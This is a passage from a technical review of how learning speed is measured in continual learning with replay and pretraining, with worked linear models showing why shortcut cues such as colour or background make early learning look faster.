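| Scratch baseline | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Replay 50 + 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Replay 100 + 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |

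Suppose Replay 50 + 50 reaches the threshold after 10 effective epochs and the scratch baseline reaches it after 15. The adaptation delay is −5 effective epochs, so the replay learner looks faster. But it took 2,000 updates and 200,000 images to get there, while the baseline took 1,500 updates and 150,000 images. If the horizontal axis counts updates or total images, the baseline reaches the threshold first.

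The replay learner would have to finish within 7.5 effective epochs to process fewer images than the baseline. In general, if a fraction *s* of its images are new, it must finish within *s* times the baseline's number of effective epochs.

If Replay 100 + 100 also took 10 effective epochs, it would need only 1,000 updates and would beat the baseline on number of updates too. But each update would use twice as many images, so it would still process 200,000 images in all.

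The share of old images therefore has a large effect on how much computation training takes. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) keeps the total batch size fixed and reduces this share, which leaves more room for new images and shortens training. In the example, reducing the share from 50% to 10% would cut the images processed per effective epoch from 20,000 to about 11,100.

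### What effective epochs leave unequal

Effective epochs equalise exposure to new data, but not the number of updates or the amount of computation. Updates on old examples also change the weights that the network uses for the new task.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives some evidence that these extra updates matter. It compares two schedules for training a language model on five subjects in turn. One schedule had 42 more steps, all of them replay. In the last stage, that schedule included 28 replay steps alongside 21 steps on the new subject, instruction following. With one type of replay, the model scored 1.19 points lower on the new subject than under the schedule with less replay. With another type, it scored 0.75 points lower, which was within the noise of the test. Replay might speed up learning in other cases, such as by maintaining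 features that the new task also needs.

Unlike the scratch baseline, a replay learner starts with weights from earlier training and continues to see old data. To separate these effects, one can train a network with random initial weights on the same mixed batches, or compare the scratch baseline with a previously trained network that uses no replay. If batch sizes are equal, the ranking is then the same whether the axis counts effective epochs, updates or images processed.

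Plotting against effective epochs can also hide differences in learning rate. If the rate drops after 1,000 updates, that is effective epoch 10 for the scratch baseline but 5 for Replay 50 + 50. If the program averages the loss over all 200 images in a batch of Replay 100 + 100, each new image has half as much influence on an update as in the baseline's batches of 100. With plain gradient descent, this is roughly like halving the learning rate for the new task. Gu and Shi report neither their batch size nor their learning-rate schedule, so readers cannot check for these differences.

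Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, changes how much a network has to learn from each one. Gu and Shi used random crops and horizontal flips in both phases of training. Stronger augmentation can lengthen training. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained networks from scratch to find objects in photographs. The networks needed 45,000 updates with the weakest augmentation and 120,000 with the strongest.

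Researchers may also freeze some of a network's layers, so that training changes only the rest. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu tested how this affects comparisons of continual learning methods in *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026). They used five methods to train ResNet-18 on five image collections, training either all eight of its blocks of layers or only the last one, two, three or six. They repeated this for 11 orders of the tasks and ranked the methods by final average accuracy.

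The rankings depended on how many blocks Iordache and colleagues trained. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average ranged from 0.49 on one collection to 0.79 on another. Five methods form ten pairs, so on average about two and a half pairs changed order on the first collection and about one on the second. The study is limited as evidence about learning speed because it compared final accuracy, and because its networks started from random weights, so the frozen layers contained random features instead of learned ones. Iordache and colleagues also used the same hyperparameters throughout, and acknowledge that this may explain some of the changes in ranking.

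Finally, effective epochs don't distinguish repeated examples from fresh ones. In ten effective epochs on 10,000 images, a network sees each image ten times. One effective epoch on 100,000 images involves the same number of views but much more variety. When Replay 50 + 50 reaches the threshold with "less new data", it has made fewer passes through the same 10,000 images. This doesn't show that it could have learned from a smaller collection, which researchers would have to test by training separate networks on smaller collections.

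### Matching updates, tokens or compute

Unlike Gu and Shi, researchers who continue the training of language models often hold the total amount of training fixed. They count tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) calls this "compute-equivalent replay". In its example, a model without replay trains on 100 billion new tokens, while a model with 5% replay trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. Both use the same amount of computation, but the replay model completes only 0.95 effective epochs of the new data. With 50% replay, it would complete 0.5.

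*Replay on Demand* (2026) follows the same practice and also matches the learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seed. The stricter fairness rules in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) call for the same new data, epochs, batch size and total updates where a method's official procedure permits, and for trainable parameter counts within 5% of each other. Replay memory is reported separately. A replay learner often can't meet all these conditions. In the example, 100 updates with batches of 100 leave no room for old images if the network must also see all 10,000 new ones.

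When training on a new task also includes data from earlier training (replay), the vertical axis has to measure the new task alone. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on medical text, with general text as replay. The training loss ended at around 2.10 without replay and about 1.47 with 50% replay, because the familiar text lowered the average. Yet the models adapted less well to medicine as the replay share rose.

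Methods can require different amounts of calculation for the same number of updates. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, adjusted for this by giving fewer updates to methods that need more calculation. On one large image collection, a simple replay baseline got 400 updates each time new data arrived. Methods that use distillation, which also trains the network to reproduce the outputs of its earlier version, got 267, and methods that need a lot of calculation to choose examples got 200. Networks that trained only their last layer got three times the baseline's updates.

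None of the methods consistently beat simple replay. The best distillation methods came close on the large collection, with an average accuracy of 54.9% against 55.9%, but on photographs of landmarks they reached only 26.4% against 35.7%. On the landmarks, the final gap for one distillation method was 11.4 points with a baseline budget of 40 updates and 3.9 points with a budget of 400. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that the methods failed because computation was limited. They allowed distillation 267 updates, assuming that it makes each update take 50% more computation. If it added only a third, the fair allowance would be 300.

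Prabhu and colleagues also use the phrase "effective training epochs", but they mean all images processed divided by all images stored. At one point in their experiment, a network had made 400 updates with batches of 1,500 images while the store held 1.5 million, which is 0.4 effective training epochs. For one of their sampling methods, which drew only on the 60,000 newest images, the same 400 updates would count as 10 effective epochs by Gu and Shi's definition.

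Computer scientists usually measure computation in FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024) converts total FLOPs, including those for side calculations such as working out which weights are important, into an equivalent number of ordinary updates. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) instead fixes the FLOPs per incoming token, so computation used for replay is not available for other uses, such as a larger model. For example, the study compares a model of 560 million weights that uses replay with a model of 1 billion weights that does not.

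Running time depends on the hardware and the program as well as on the method. *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (2025) lists average times per epoch of 3.03 seconds for basic replay, 5.03 for DER++ and 28.86 for a method called GSS. Running time is also not always proportional to the number of updates. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) compares replay spread throughout training with replay in separate sessions. The first schedule made 16,885 replay updates and took 8.8 minutes in all, while the second made 480 and took 1.4 minutes, so the first made 35 times as many replay updates but took only about six times as long. Both of these times come from single runs.

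The best axis depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | What to count |
|---|---|
| How many examples do people need to collect and label? | Different new-task examples |
| How much does a network learn from each pass through the new data? | Effective epochs |
| How many weight changes does learning take? | Updates, with equal batch sizes |
| Which method needs the least computation? | FLOPs, or total tokens for language models of the same size |
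| Which network will be ready first? | Running time on the machine in question |

Effective epochs are a sensible main axis for studying what earlier training contributed, because networks at the same point on that axis have had the same exposure to the new task. But the replay learner's lead in the worked example disappears when the axis counts updates or images, so its extra training may fully explain the lead. A lead on all three axes would be harder to attribute to replay, although it could still come from a shortcut cue.

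### Who pays for the earlier training?

All these counts start when the new task begins, so they exclude the earlier training. Taylor and Stone call this the target-task time scenario, and contrast it with the total time scenario, which adds the time spent on earlier tasks.

"Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains: A Survey" (Taylor and Stone, 2009) recommends counting total time, including time spent on earlier tasks, when a person designs a sequence of easier tasks to teach a difficult one. The sequence is worthwhile only if it takes less time than learning the difficult task directly. Target-task time, which counts only time on the new task, suits a learner that must reuse past experience, since the time spent gaining that experience can't be recovered. Most of the surveyed methods relied on a person to choose the earlier tasks but ignored the time spent on them.

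Counting the earlier training can make a large difference. Suppose it took 20 epochs on 20,000 images, or 400,000 images in all. A network without replay then reaches the threshold on a new task of 10,000 images in 10 epochs instead of 15, which saves 50,000 images. The earlier training used eight times as many images as it saved on this task. If the same pretrained weights give the same saving on other new tasks, the total saving will equal the earlier training after eight new tasks, including the first.

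Taylor and Stone also use learning time as a proxy for the amount of data needed, because programs that learn by trial and reward get data only by acting. Learning time is not a proxy for the amount of data when a network learns from labelled images, because it can process the same images any number of times.

### Longer schedules and ImageNet pretraining

The best-known experiment on this question dates from 2018, when most systems for finding objects in photographs started from networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) asked whether this earlier training improved the final result or only let the systems reach it sooner. They trained object-finding systems on COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs in which people have marked the objects, and started some networks from ImageNet weights and others from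 random weights.

The researchers kept the hyperparameters that earlier researchers had chosen for pretrained networks, but changed how the network rescales its internal values and trained it for longer. The table shows scores out of 100 for a system based on ResNet-50. Each column is a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, and a 1× schedule is 90,000 updates.

| Starting weights | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
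|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| Random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

With the 2× schedule, which was typical for fine-tuning, pretraining appears to add 3.5 points. With the 6× schedule, the network trained from scratch is 0.2 points ahead. A larger network trained from scratch similarly goes from 3.6 points behind to 0.5 points ahead.

He and colleagues argued that longer training was also fairer, because the pretrained network had already seen many images. They compared the 2× schedule plus 100 epochs on ImageNet with the 6× schedule from scratch. Their assumptions about the size of the images and the number of objects in each give roughly these totals:

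| Amount of training | ImageNet, then COCO | COCO only |
|---|---|---|
| COCO epochs | 24 | 72 |
| Images | 131 million | 8.5 million |
| Labelled objects | 148 million | 60 million |
| Pixels | 9.5 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

The pretrained network needs a third as many COCO epochs as the network trained from scratch, but about 15 times as many images in total. Measured in pixels, which He and colleagues considered arguably the best measure, the two are nearly equal because COCO photographs are much larger. This comparison still favors pretraining, because the network trained from scratch ends with a higher score. It had already passed the pretrained network's 40.3 with the 4× schedule, which takes about 6 trillion pixels. However, ImageNet weights are freely available, so a researcher who downloads them doesn't have to repeat the earlier training.

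He and colleagues also trained on smaller parts of COCO, which tests whether a network needs more distinct examples or just more passes over the same ones. With 10,000 photographs, the pretrained network scored 26.0 after 60,000 updates and the network trained from scratch scored 25.9 after 220,000. With 3,500 photographs, the scores were 16.0 and 9.3, and longer training did not make up the difference. With 1,000, they were 9.9 and 3.5, and choosing hyperparameters specifically for the scratch network raised its score only to 5.4. The scratch network eventually matched the pretrained network's loss on the training photographs, so it could fit the examples but had too few to do well on new ones.

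Later studies also found that pretraining can save time without improving the final score, but that its effect on the score depends on the augmentation and the amount of data. With all of COCO and their weakest augmentation, Zoph and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining raised the score from 39.2 to 39.5. With their strongest augmentation, it lowered the score from 44.3 to 43.3. With only 20% of the photographs, it raised the score from 30.7 to 33.3. Fine-tuning was 1.3 to 8 times as fast as training from scratch, depending on the pretrained network, the augmentation and the amount of data.

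*Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) describes pretraining on COCO itself, which took about 91% less computing time than ImageNet pretraining. The resulting system scored 1.8 points higher than a typical ImageNet system with the 1× schedule. Counting only target-task time would be misleading here, because it would leave out the pretraining on the same photographs. *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection* (2022) reports that freezing the pretrained layers also saves computation, and that it improved detection as long as the rest of the system was large enough.

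The type of pretraining also matters. In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on COCO with a newer kind of network. They trained pretrained networks for up to 100 epochs and networks with random weights for up to 400. At the larger of the two network sizes they tested, networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures reached a best score of 49.3, below the 50.7 reached from random weights. Networks pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, by either of two methods, reached 53.3. All the pretrained networks learned roughly four times as fast as those with random weights, so one could not tell from the speed-up which kinds of pretraining would improve the final score.

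## Why does a shortcut cue make early learning faster?

Adding a shortcut cue to a task can make a network's loss fall sooner, even when the cue predicts the label less reliably than the core feature does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the labels in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Gu and Shi's magenta square, for example, is more available than the outline of a fish.

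### Predictivity and availability

To vary predictivity and availability independently, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with one core feature and one shortcut feature. Each feature was a single number, and its predictivity was the probability that its sign matched the label. They spread both numbers over 100 input values and multiplied each by a factor, where a larger factor made the feature more available.

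Some reliance on a less predictive feature makes statistical sense, because it can add information to the more predictive one. The study therefore compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and defined shortcut bias as the network's excess reliance on the shortcut. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut's factor was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias.

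The same thing happened with images. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and made the circle more available by making it larger. With a size ratio of 4, the network relied too much on the circle even when the square's colour predicted the label better. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Networks did better on birds with the wrong background when the birds were larger, or when the experimenters removed the background's colour or parts of the background.

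These experiments measured what networks rely on after training. A small model that can be solved exactly shows how the availability of cues affects the order in which a network learns them.

### A model with two features

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature *x*_c always equals the label. The cue *x*_s is 3 or −3, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time. The core feature is therefore more predictive, and the cue, being larger, is more available. The model's output is

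*f* = *w*_c *x*_c + *w*_s *x*_s

and both weights start at zero. The loss is the average of (*y* − *f*)², which starts at 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of the error times the feature:

d*w*_c/d*t* = average of (*y* − *f*) *x*_c

d*w*_s/d*t* = average of (*y* − *f*) *x*_s

Time *t* is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, which is assumed to be small. (These are the equations for half the squared loss, which avoids a factor of 2.)

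At the start the output is zero, so the error equals *y*. The average of *y* times the core feature is 1, and the average of *y* times the cue is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, so the cue's weight initially grows 2.7 times as fast. Each feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value, and the cue is 3 times as large as the core feature. On inputs where the cue agrees with the label, its first contribution is therefore 2.7 × 3 = 8.1 times the core feature's.

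In general, a cue of size *a* that agrees with the label in a share *p* of inputs starts with *a*²(2*p* − 1) times the core feature's contribution. Size is squared, unlike predictivity, because it affects both how fast the weight grows and how much the weight changes the output. A cue of size 3 would therefore contribute more than the core feature at first even if it agreed with the label only 56% of the time. If earlier training made a network more sensitive to the cue, the effect would be much like increasing *a*.

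The lead then slows the learning of the core feature. By time 0.5, the output for a label of +1 is 0.92 when the cue agrees, so those inputs have little error left and barely change the weights. The core feature's weight is growing at 0.15 per unit of time, compared with 0.61 at that time in a model that has only the core feature. More than half of the 0.15 comes from the 5% of inputs where the cue conflicts with the label.

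| Time | Output for label +1, cue agrees | Output for label +1, cue conflicts | Loss with the cue | Loss with the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | −0.44 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | −0.60 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

The exact solution has two modes, which are combinations of the weights whose errors shrink independently. Their rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the features:

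| | Core | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | 1 | 2.7 |
| **Cue** | 2.7 | 9 |

The eigenvalues are 5 ± √23.29, or about 9.83 and 0.174. The fast mode raises both weights, mainly the cue's. The slow mode moves weight from the cue to the core feature. The loss is

*L*(*t*) = 0.841 e^(−19.7*t*) + 0.159 e^(−0.348*t*)

where the rates have doubled because the loss squares the error. With the core feature alone, the loss is e^(−2*t*).

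With the cue, the model reaches a loss of 0.2 sooner but a loss of 0.05 later. It reaches 0.2 at time 0.145, compared with time 0.80 for the core feature alone, and 0.05 at time 3.3, compared with time 1.5. The two curves cross at about time 1.1, when both losses are 0.11, so whether the cue seems to help depends on the loss threshold.

The delay comes from the conflicting inputs, which the model gets wrong until about time 3.2. An output with the wrong sign has a squared error of more than 1, so while the model gets 5% of its inputs wrong, those inputs alone keep the loss above 0.05.

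The result depends on the cue's size as well as its reliability. With a cue of size 1 that still agrees 95% of the time, the model reaches 0.2 at time 0.48 and 0.05 at time 1.2. Both times are earlier than with the core feature alone. The model never gets the conflicting inputs wrong, and the delay appears only at thresholds below about 0.04.

The comparison also uses the same learning rate for both models. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2, so the model with the large cue needs a rate below about 0.2. The model with only the core feature could use a rate of 1 and reach zero loss in one update. Tuning the learning rate separately for each model would remove the cue's advantage.

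The cue's advantage would also not show up in accuracy. After one update, the model with the cue gets 95% of inputs right and the model without it gets all of them right, because the core feature here is as simple as the cue and contains no noise. A cue can make accuracy rise faster when the core feature is harder to compute.

Given enough time, this model stops using the cue. That agrees with a proof by Hermann and colleagues that availability does not bias a trained linear network. They find that availability does bias networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and are standard in image recognition. According to their analysis, a ReLU network will always rely more on the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof uses several approximations, including treating the network as very wide with one hidden layer.

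### A cue that competes with a harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer from start to finish. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive-or problem (XOR) that Hamey used. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, and the rest are noise.

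The cue agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the inputs, called the majority group, and has the opposite sign in the rest, called the minority group. A small λ therefore means that the cue and the label are strongly correlated. Every update uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network cannot memorise old ones.

They divide training into three phases.

1. **Phase Ia.** Each hidden neuron has a weight on the cue and a weight on its connection to the output. If the two have opposite signs, training shrinks the cue weight through zero until the signs match. This phase is very short, with a number of updates proportional to √(log *d* / *d*).
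2. **Phase Ib.** The cue weights grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal also grow, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, which is 100 if inputs have 10,000 numbers. After a number of updates proportional to log log *d*, the network's answers on typical inputs depend entirely on the cue.
3. **Phase II.** This phase takes up most of training. The network is now confidently right on the majority group, so those examples produce little gradient. The cue weights grow more slowly, and growth of the signal weights almost stops.

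The slowdown in Phase II is the same effect as in the two-feature model, where inputs that the cue already explains barely change the core feature's weight. In Phase Ib, the cue only has a head start and does not yet suppress the signal.

The main theorem gives the accuracy on each group at the end of training. With probability at least 1 − *d*^(−*C*), where *C* is a large constant,

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − *d*^(−*C*)

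minority accuracy ≤ *d*^(−*C*)

As *d* grows, the network gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong. It makes these errors after roughly as much training as it would need to learn XOR without the cue, according to an earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow.

The learning curve therefore reaches an overall accuracy of about 1 − λ very early. The time this takes grows with log log *d*, whereas in the earlier proof the time for XOR alone grows with log *d*. For a million inputs, log log *d* is 2.6 and log *d* is 13.8, although each is multiplied by an unknown constant. The cue can therefore make the network look much faster if the threshold is below 1 − λ, but the run is censored if the threshold is above that.

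The theorem assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the minority's share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar need this assumption only for Phase II, so their account of the fast start also holds when the minority share is constant. Their proof that the network fails to learn the signal requires the share to shrink.

The reason is a balance between the two groups. In Phase II, the growth of the cue weights is proportional to

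1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

where γ measures how confidently the network follows the cue. This is positive until γ reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 if the minority makes up 10% of the data. Beyond that point, the few large errors on the minority outweigh the many small ones on the majority, and the cue weights begin to shrink. If the minority share is vanishingly small, training ends before γ gets that far.

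In simulations with 100 input numbers and larger values of λ, the cue weights did rise and then fall. Several neurons began to respond to the XOR signal after about 500 updates. In other simulations, the network eventually classified both groups correctly when λ was large enough. Some neurons responded to the signal and others to the cue, so the network had not forgotten the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this evidence as preliminary.

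They also derive when the signal would overtake the cue in an idealised single neuron. If *s* is the initial strength of the signal and γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), the time is about

τ = log(√γ* / *s*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*)

With *s* = 0.01, τ is about 13 for a minority share of 10% and 59 for a share of 1%. Reliance on the cue therefore lasts much longer when conflicting examples are rarer. The formula assumes the cue weight has already reached its balance point and ignores how the growing signal affects the errors.

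The results apply to small networks, inputs made only of +1 and −1, and a single cue that competes with a single signal. Images contain many cues and many signals, and networks usually train on the same images many times. A proof that a cue can cause both the fast start and the later failure is still useful, because experiments on real images can rarely separate the two features so cleanly.

### Eigenvalues and learning speed

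The two modes in the linear example are a simple case of a more general result about very wide networks. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix with one entry for each pair of training examples, which measures how much an update on one changes the network's output on the other. In an infinitely wide network, this matrix stays fixed during training. The labels can then be broken into separate patterns, the matrix's eigenvectors. Under squared loss, the remaining error in each pattern after time *t* is

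initial error × e^(−ηκ*t*)

where η is the learning rate and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues are faster to learn.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to shortcuts. For a linear network and data that falls into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, they prove that a pattern's eigenvalue tends to be larger when its cluster contains more of the data or has a larger average input. If 95% of waterbirds are on water, the clusters in which the cue agrees with the label are the largest, so the network learns the cue quickly. A cue's availability may therefore come from its size in each input, as in the two-feature model, from how common it is in the data, or from both.

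Large clusters also keep a larger influence on the network's answers after training, but only if the examples within each cluster vary. When Lim and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on clusters with almost no variation, changing the clusters' sizes didn't move the boundary between the two classes. With more variation, the boundary tilted in favour of the large clusters. In the two-feature model, the core feature doesn't vary within a class, so the cue's weight eventually returns to zero. Real photographs vary more, so longer training may not remove a cue's influence.

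They then measured the availability of a set of labels by how well it aligned with the kernel's largest eigenvalues. On digit images with a patch in the corner, enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels made the cue more available. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a shortcut label was more available to a pretrained ResNet-18 than the true label.

The photographs provide weaker evidence than the digits. Lim and colleagues based each shortcut label on what the trained network predicted for most members of each group, so it is unsurprising that the network's predictions matched the shortcut labels better than the true labels. The difference was also small, at about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% against 95.1% on CelebA.

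### Colour before shape

Colored-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour serves as a cue. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to tell digits below 5 from the others. The networks learned the colour rapidly at the start, and the digit class became dominant only later. The two-feature model predicts this order, and the simulations of XOR with a constant minority share show a similar one.

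Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the labels. Li and colleagues explain this with a result about the matrix of similarities between inputs. If a pattern is weaker than the noise, the noise hides it almost completely. If the pattern is stronger than the noise by a factor of *r*, the squared alignment between the true pattern and the pattern recovered from the noisy data approaches 1 − 1/*r*². This is 0.89 for a pattern three times as strong as the noise and 0.31 for one 1.2 times as strong. The same noise can therefore hide a faint core feature while leaving a strong cue nearly intact.

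Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. In Li and colleagues' theoretical model, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. But the model assumes that the network starts with one subnetwork for each feature, and that each example strengthens mainly one of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations offer some support for separate subnetworks, but these formed during training and only when the minority was large enough. Random batches also don't guarantee that a network avoids the shortcut, because the network in their theorem trains on random batches, though large ones, and still fails to learn the signal.

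### Is an early feature a spurious one?

Some methods for reducing shortcut use assume that networks learn spurious features first. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly and then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first network has learned only the cue, its mistakes will mostly be examples where the cue conflicts with the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the first network must train long enough to learn the cue, and their Phase I gives a minimum time for that. If the core feature were easier to learn, the mistakes would instead be a mixture of unusual, blurred or mislabelled examples.

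The assumption often holds in datasets built to study shortcuts, because researchers choose cues that are easy to learn. But a cue isn't necessarily spurious just because a network learns it early. Li and colleagues note that the usual definitions of a shortcut require both that it is easy to learn and that a network relying on it has not learned to solve the task. Early learning is evidence only that the cue is easy to learn.

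Suppose we exchange the feature sizes in the two-feature model, so that the core feature has size 3 and still determines the label, while the cue has size 1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The eigenvalues are still 9.83 and 0.174, but the fast mode now consists mainly of the core feature. The model reaches a loss of 0.2 at time 0.08, compared with 0.145 when the cue was the larger feature, and almost all of this early progress comes from the core feature. The model also gets the conflicting inputs right from the first update.

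Networks can differ in how early they learn the same feature. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs where most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. When the network started from random weights, the label based on colour was more available than the true label. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, made the true label the more available of the two throughout training, and the network's predictions followed it more closely.

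*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali et al., 2023), a study of photographs and medical images, argues that a spurious feature is harmful only if it is easier for a given network to learn than the core feature. The study measures difficulty by prediction depth, which is roughly the earliest layer at which the network's final answer for an image can be read from its internal values. A group of images with unusually shallow predictions early in training is a reason to look for a cue, but not proof of one, since some images are easy for legitimate reasons. The study also found that tracking accuracy alone during training was not enough to detect spurious features.

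The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a network may come to rely on a cue that it appeared to learn late. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained ResNet-18 from random weights. They compared its predictions during training with the true labels and with labels based only on the background. The predictions matched the true labels better early on, but matched the background labels better by the end.

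The network had first learned a different shortcut, which was to call every bird a landbird because most of the training examples were landbirds. That answer matched the true labels more often than it matched the backgrounds, so anyone who looked only at which label the network matched first would have wrongly concluded that it learned the core feature before the background cue.

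## What else makes a previously trained network learn faster?

Even when a task contains no shortcut cue, a previously trained network may learn it faster than one trained from scratch for reasons other than reusable features. In 2019 and 2020, several research groups removed the features a pretrained network could reuse and found that much of its speed advantage remained. Later work has found cases in which the advantage disappears along with the features. A language model may also start fast because it already had the skill or had already seen the answers.

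### Random weights with a pretrained scale

Programs that diagnose disease from medical images often start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, although a retina looks nothing like the animals and household objects in ImageNet. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared such networks with networks trained from scratch on two tasks: detecting damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina, with about 250,000 training images, and recognising five conditions in chest X-rays, with 223,000.

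They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. On the eye photographs, pretraining raised the final AUC of ResNet-50 only from 96.4% to 96.7%, and it changed the final AUC of four smaller networks by at most 0.1 points. But the pretrained networks consistently learned faster.

To test whether features were responsible for the faster learning, Raghu and colleagues drew new random weights for each layer from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's pretrained weights. The new weights had the scale of the pretrained ones but none of their features. ResNet-50 still learned considerably faster from them than from ordinary random weights on the eye photographs and on four of the five chest conditions. The effect was weaker in smaller networks.

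Shuffling the pretrained weights, which keeps their exact distribution, gave about the same learning speed as redrawing them. Leaving them in place made learning faster still. Shuffling changes only which weight goes where, so the rest of the advantage must come from how the weights relate to each other.

The redrawn weights also helped final performance when there were few images. The table shows the AUC of ResNet-50 on the eye photographs.

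| Starting weights | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Random, with the pretrained mean and variance | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Ordinary random | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

With 10,000 images, the right scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added.

A tiny network shows why scale affects speed. Let the output be *f* = *abx*, where *a* and *b* are weights in successive layers and *x* is the input. The gradient for *a* is proportional to *b*, and the gradient for *b* is proportional to *a*. One small update therefore changes the output by about

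learning rate × error × *x*² × (*a*² + *b*²)

The last factor is 0.02 if both weights are 0.1 and 0.5 if both are 0.5, so the same learning rate moves the output 25 times as far with the larger weights. In ResNet-50, which rescales the values inside each layer, larger weights have the opposite effect, because a step of a given size is a smaller relative change to a large weight. In both cases, changing the scale of the weights works much like changing the learning rate.

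Raghu and colleagues used standard hyperparameters and did not tune them for each network, which may weaken their comparison. A network trained from scratch might have closed some of the gap in speed with a better learning rate.

They also copied only some of the pretrained layers, starting from the one nearest the input, and counted the updates that ResNet-50 needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first layer increased the speed more than any later addition did, even though the later additions were blocks of several layers. The networks' final representations show a similar pattern. On a similarity index, the first layers of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for two networks trained from different random weights. In the last block of layers, the scores were 0.31 and 0.28, so the earlier training had little effect on the similarity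 there.

The first layer of an ImageNet network contains many Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges of a certain width and angle. Raghu and colleagues generated such filters from a mathematical formula and put them in a network whose other weights were random. It learned as fast as a network with a pretrained first layer. This part of the speed-up came from reusable features, but they are so generic that they can be produced without training on ImageNet. In one of the smaller networks, training on the new task erased some of the pretrained Gabor filters.

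### Images cut into blocks

One can also change the new task so that the pretrained features no longer fit it, instead of removing the features from the weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They cut each image into equal square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Parts of objects remain visible when the blocks are large, but only the collection of colours remains when each block is a single pixel. In the most extreme version, they also moved each pixel's red, green and blue values independently, which scrambled the colours.

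Neyshabur and colleagues measured speed as the average accuracy on the training images over 100 epochs, a version of the area under the learning curve. As the blocks became smaller and the images lost their recognisable content, the network trained from scratch slowed down drastically while the pretrained network's speed stayed fairly stable, so the pretrained network's lead grew. They concluded that the speed benefit of pretraining does not depend on feature reuse, and attributed it to low-level statistics such as the distribution of pixel values.

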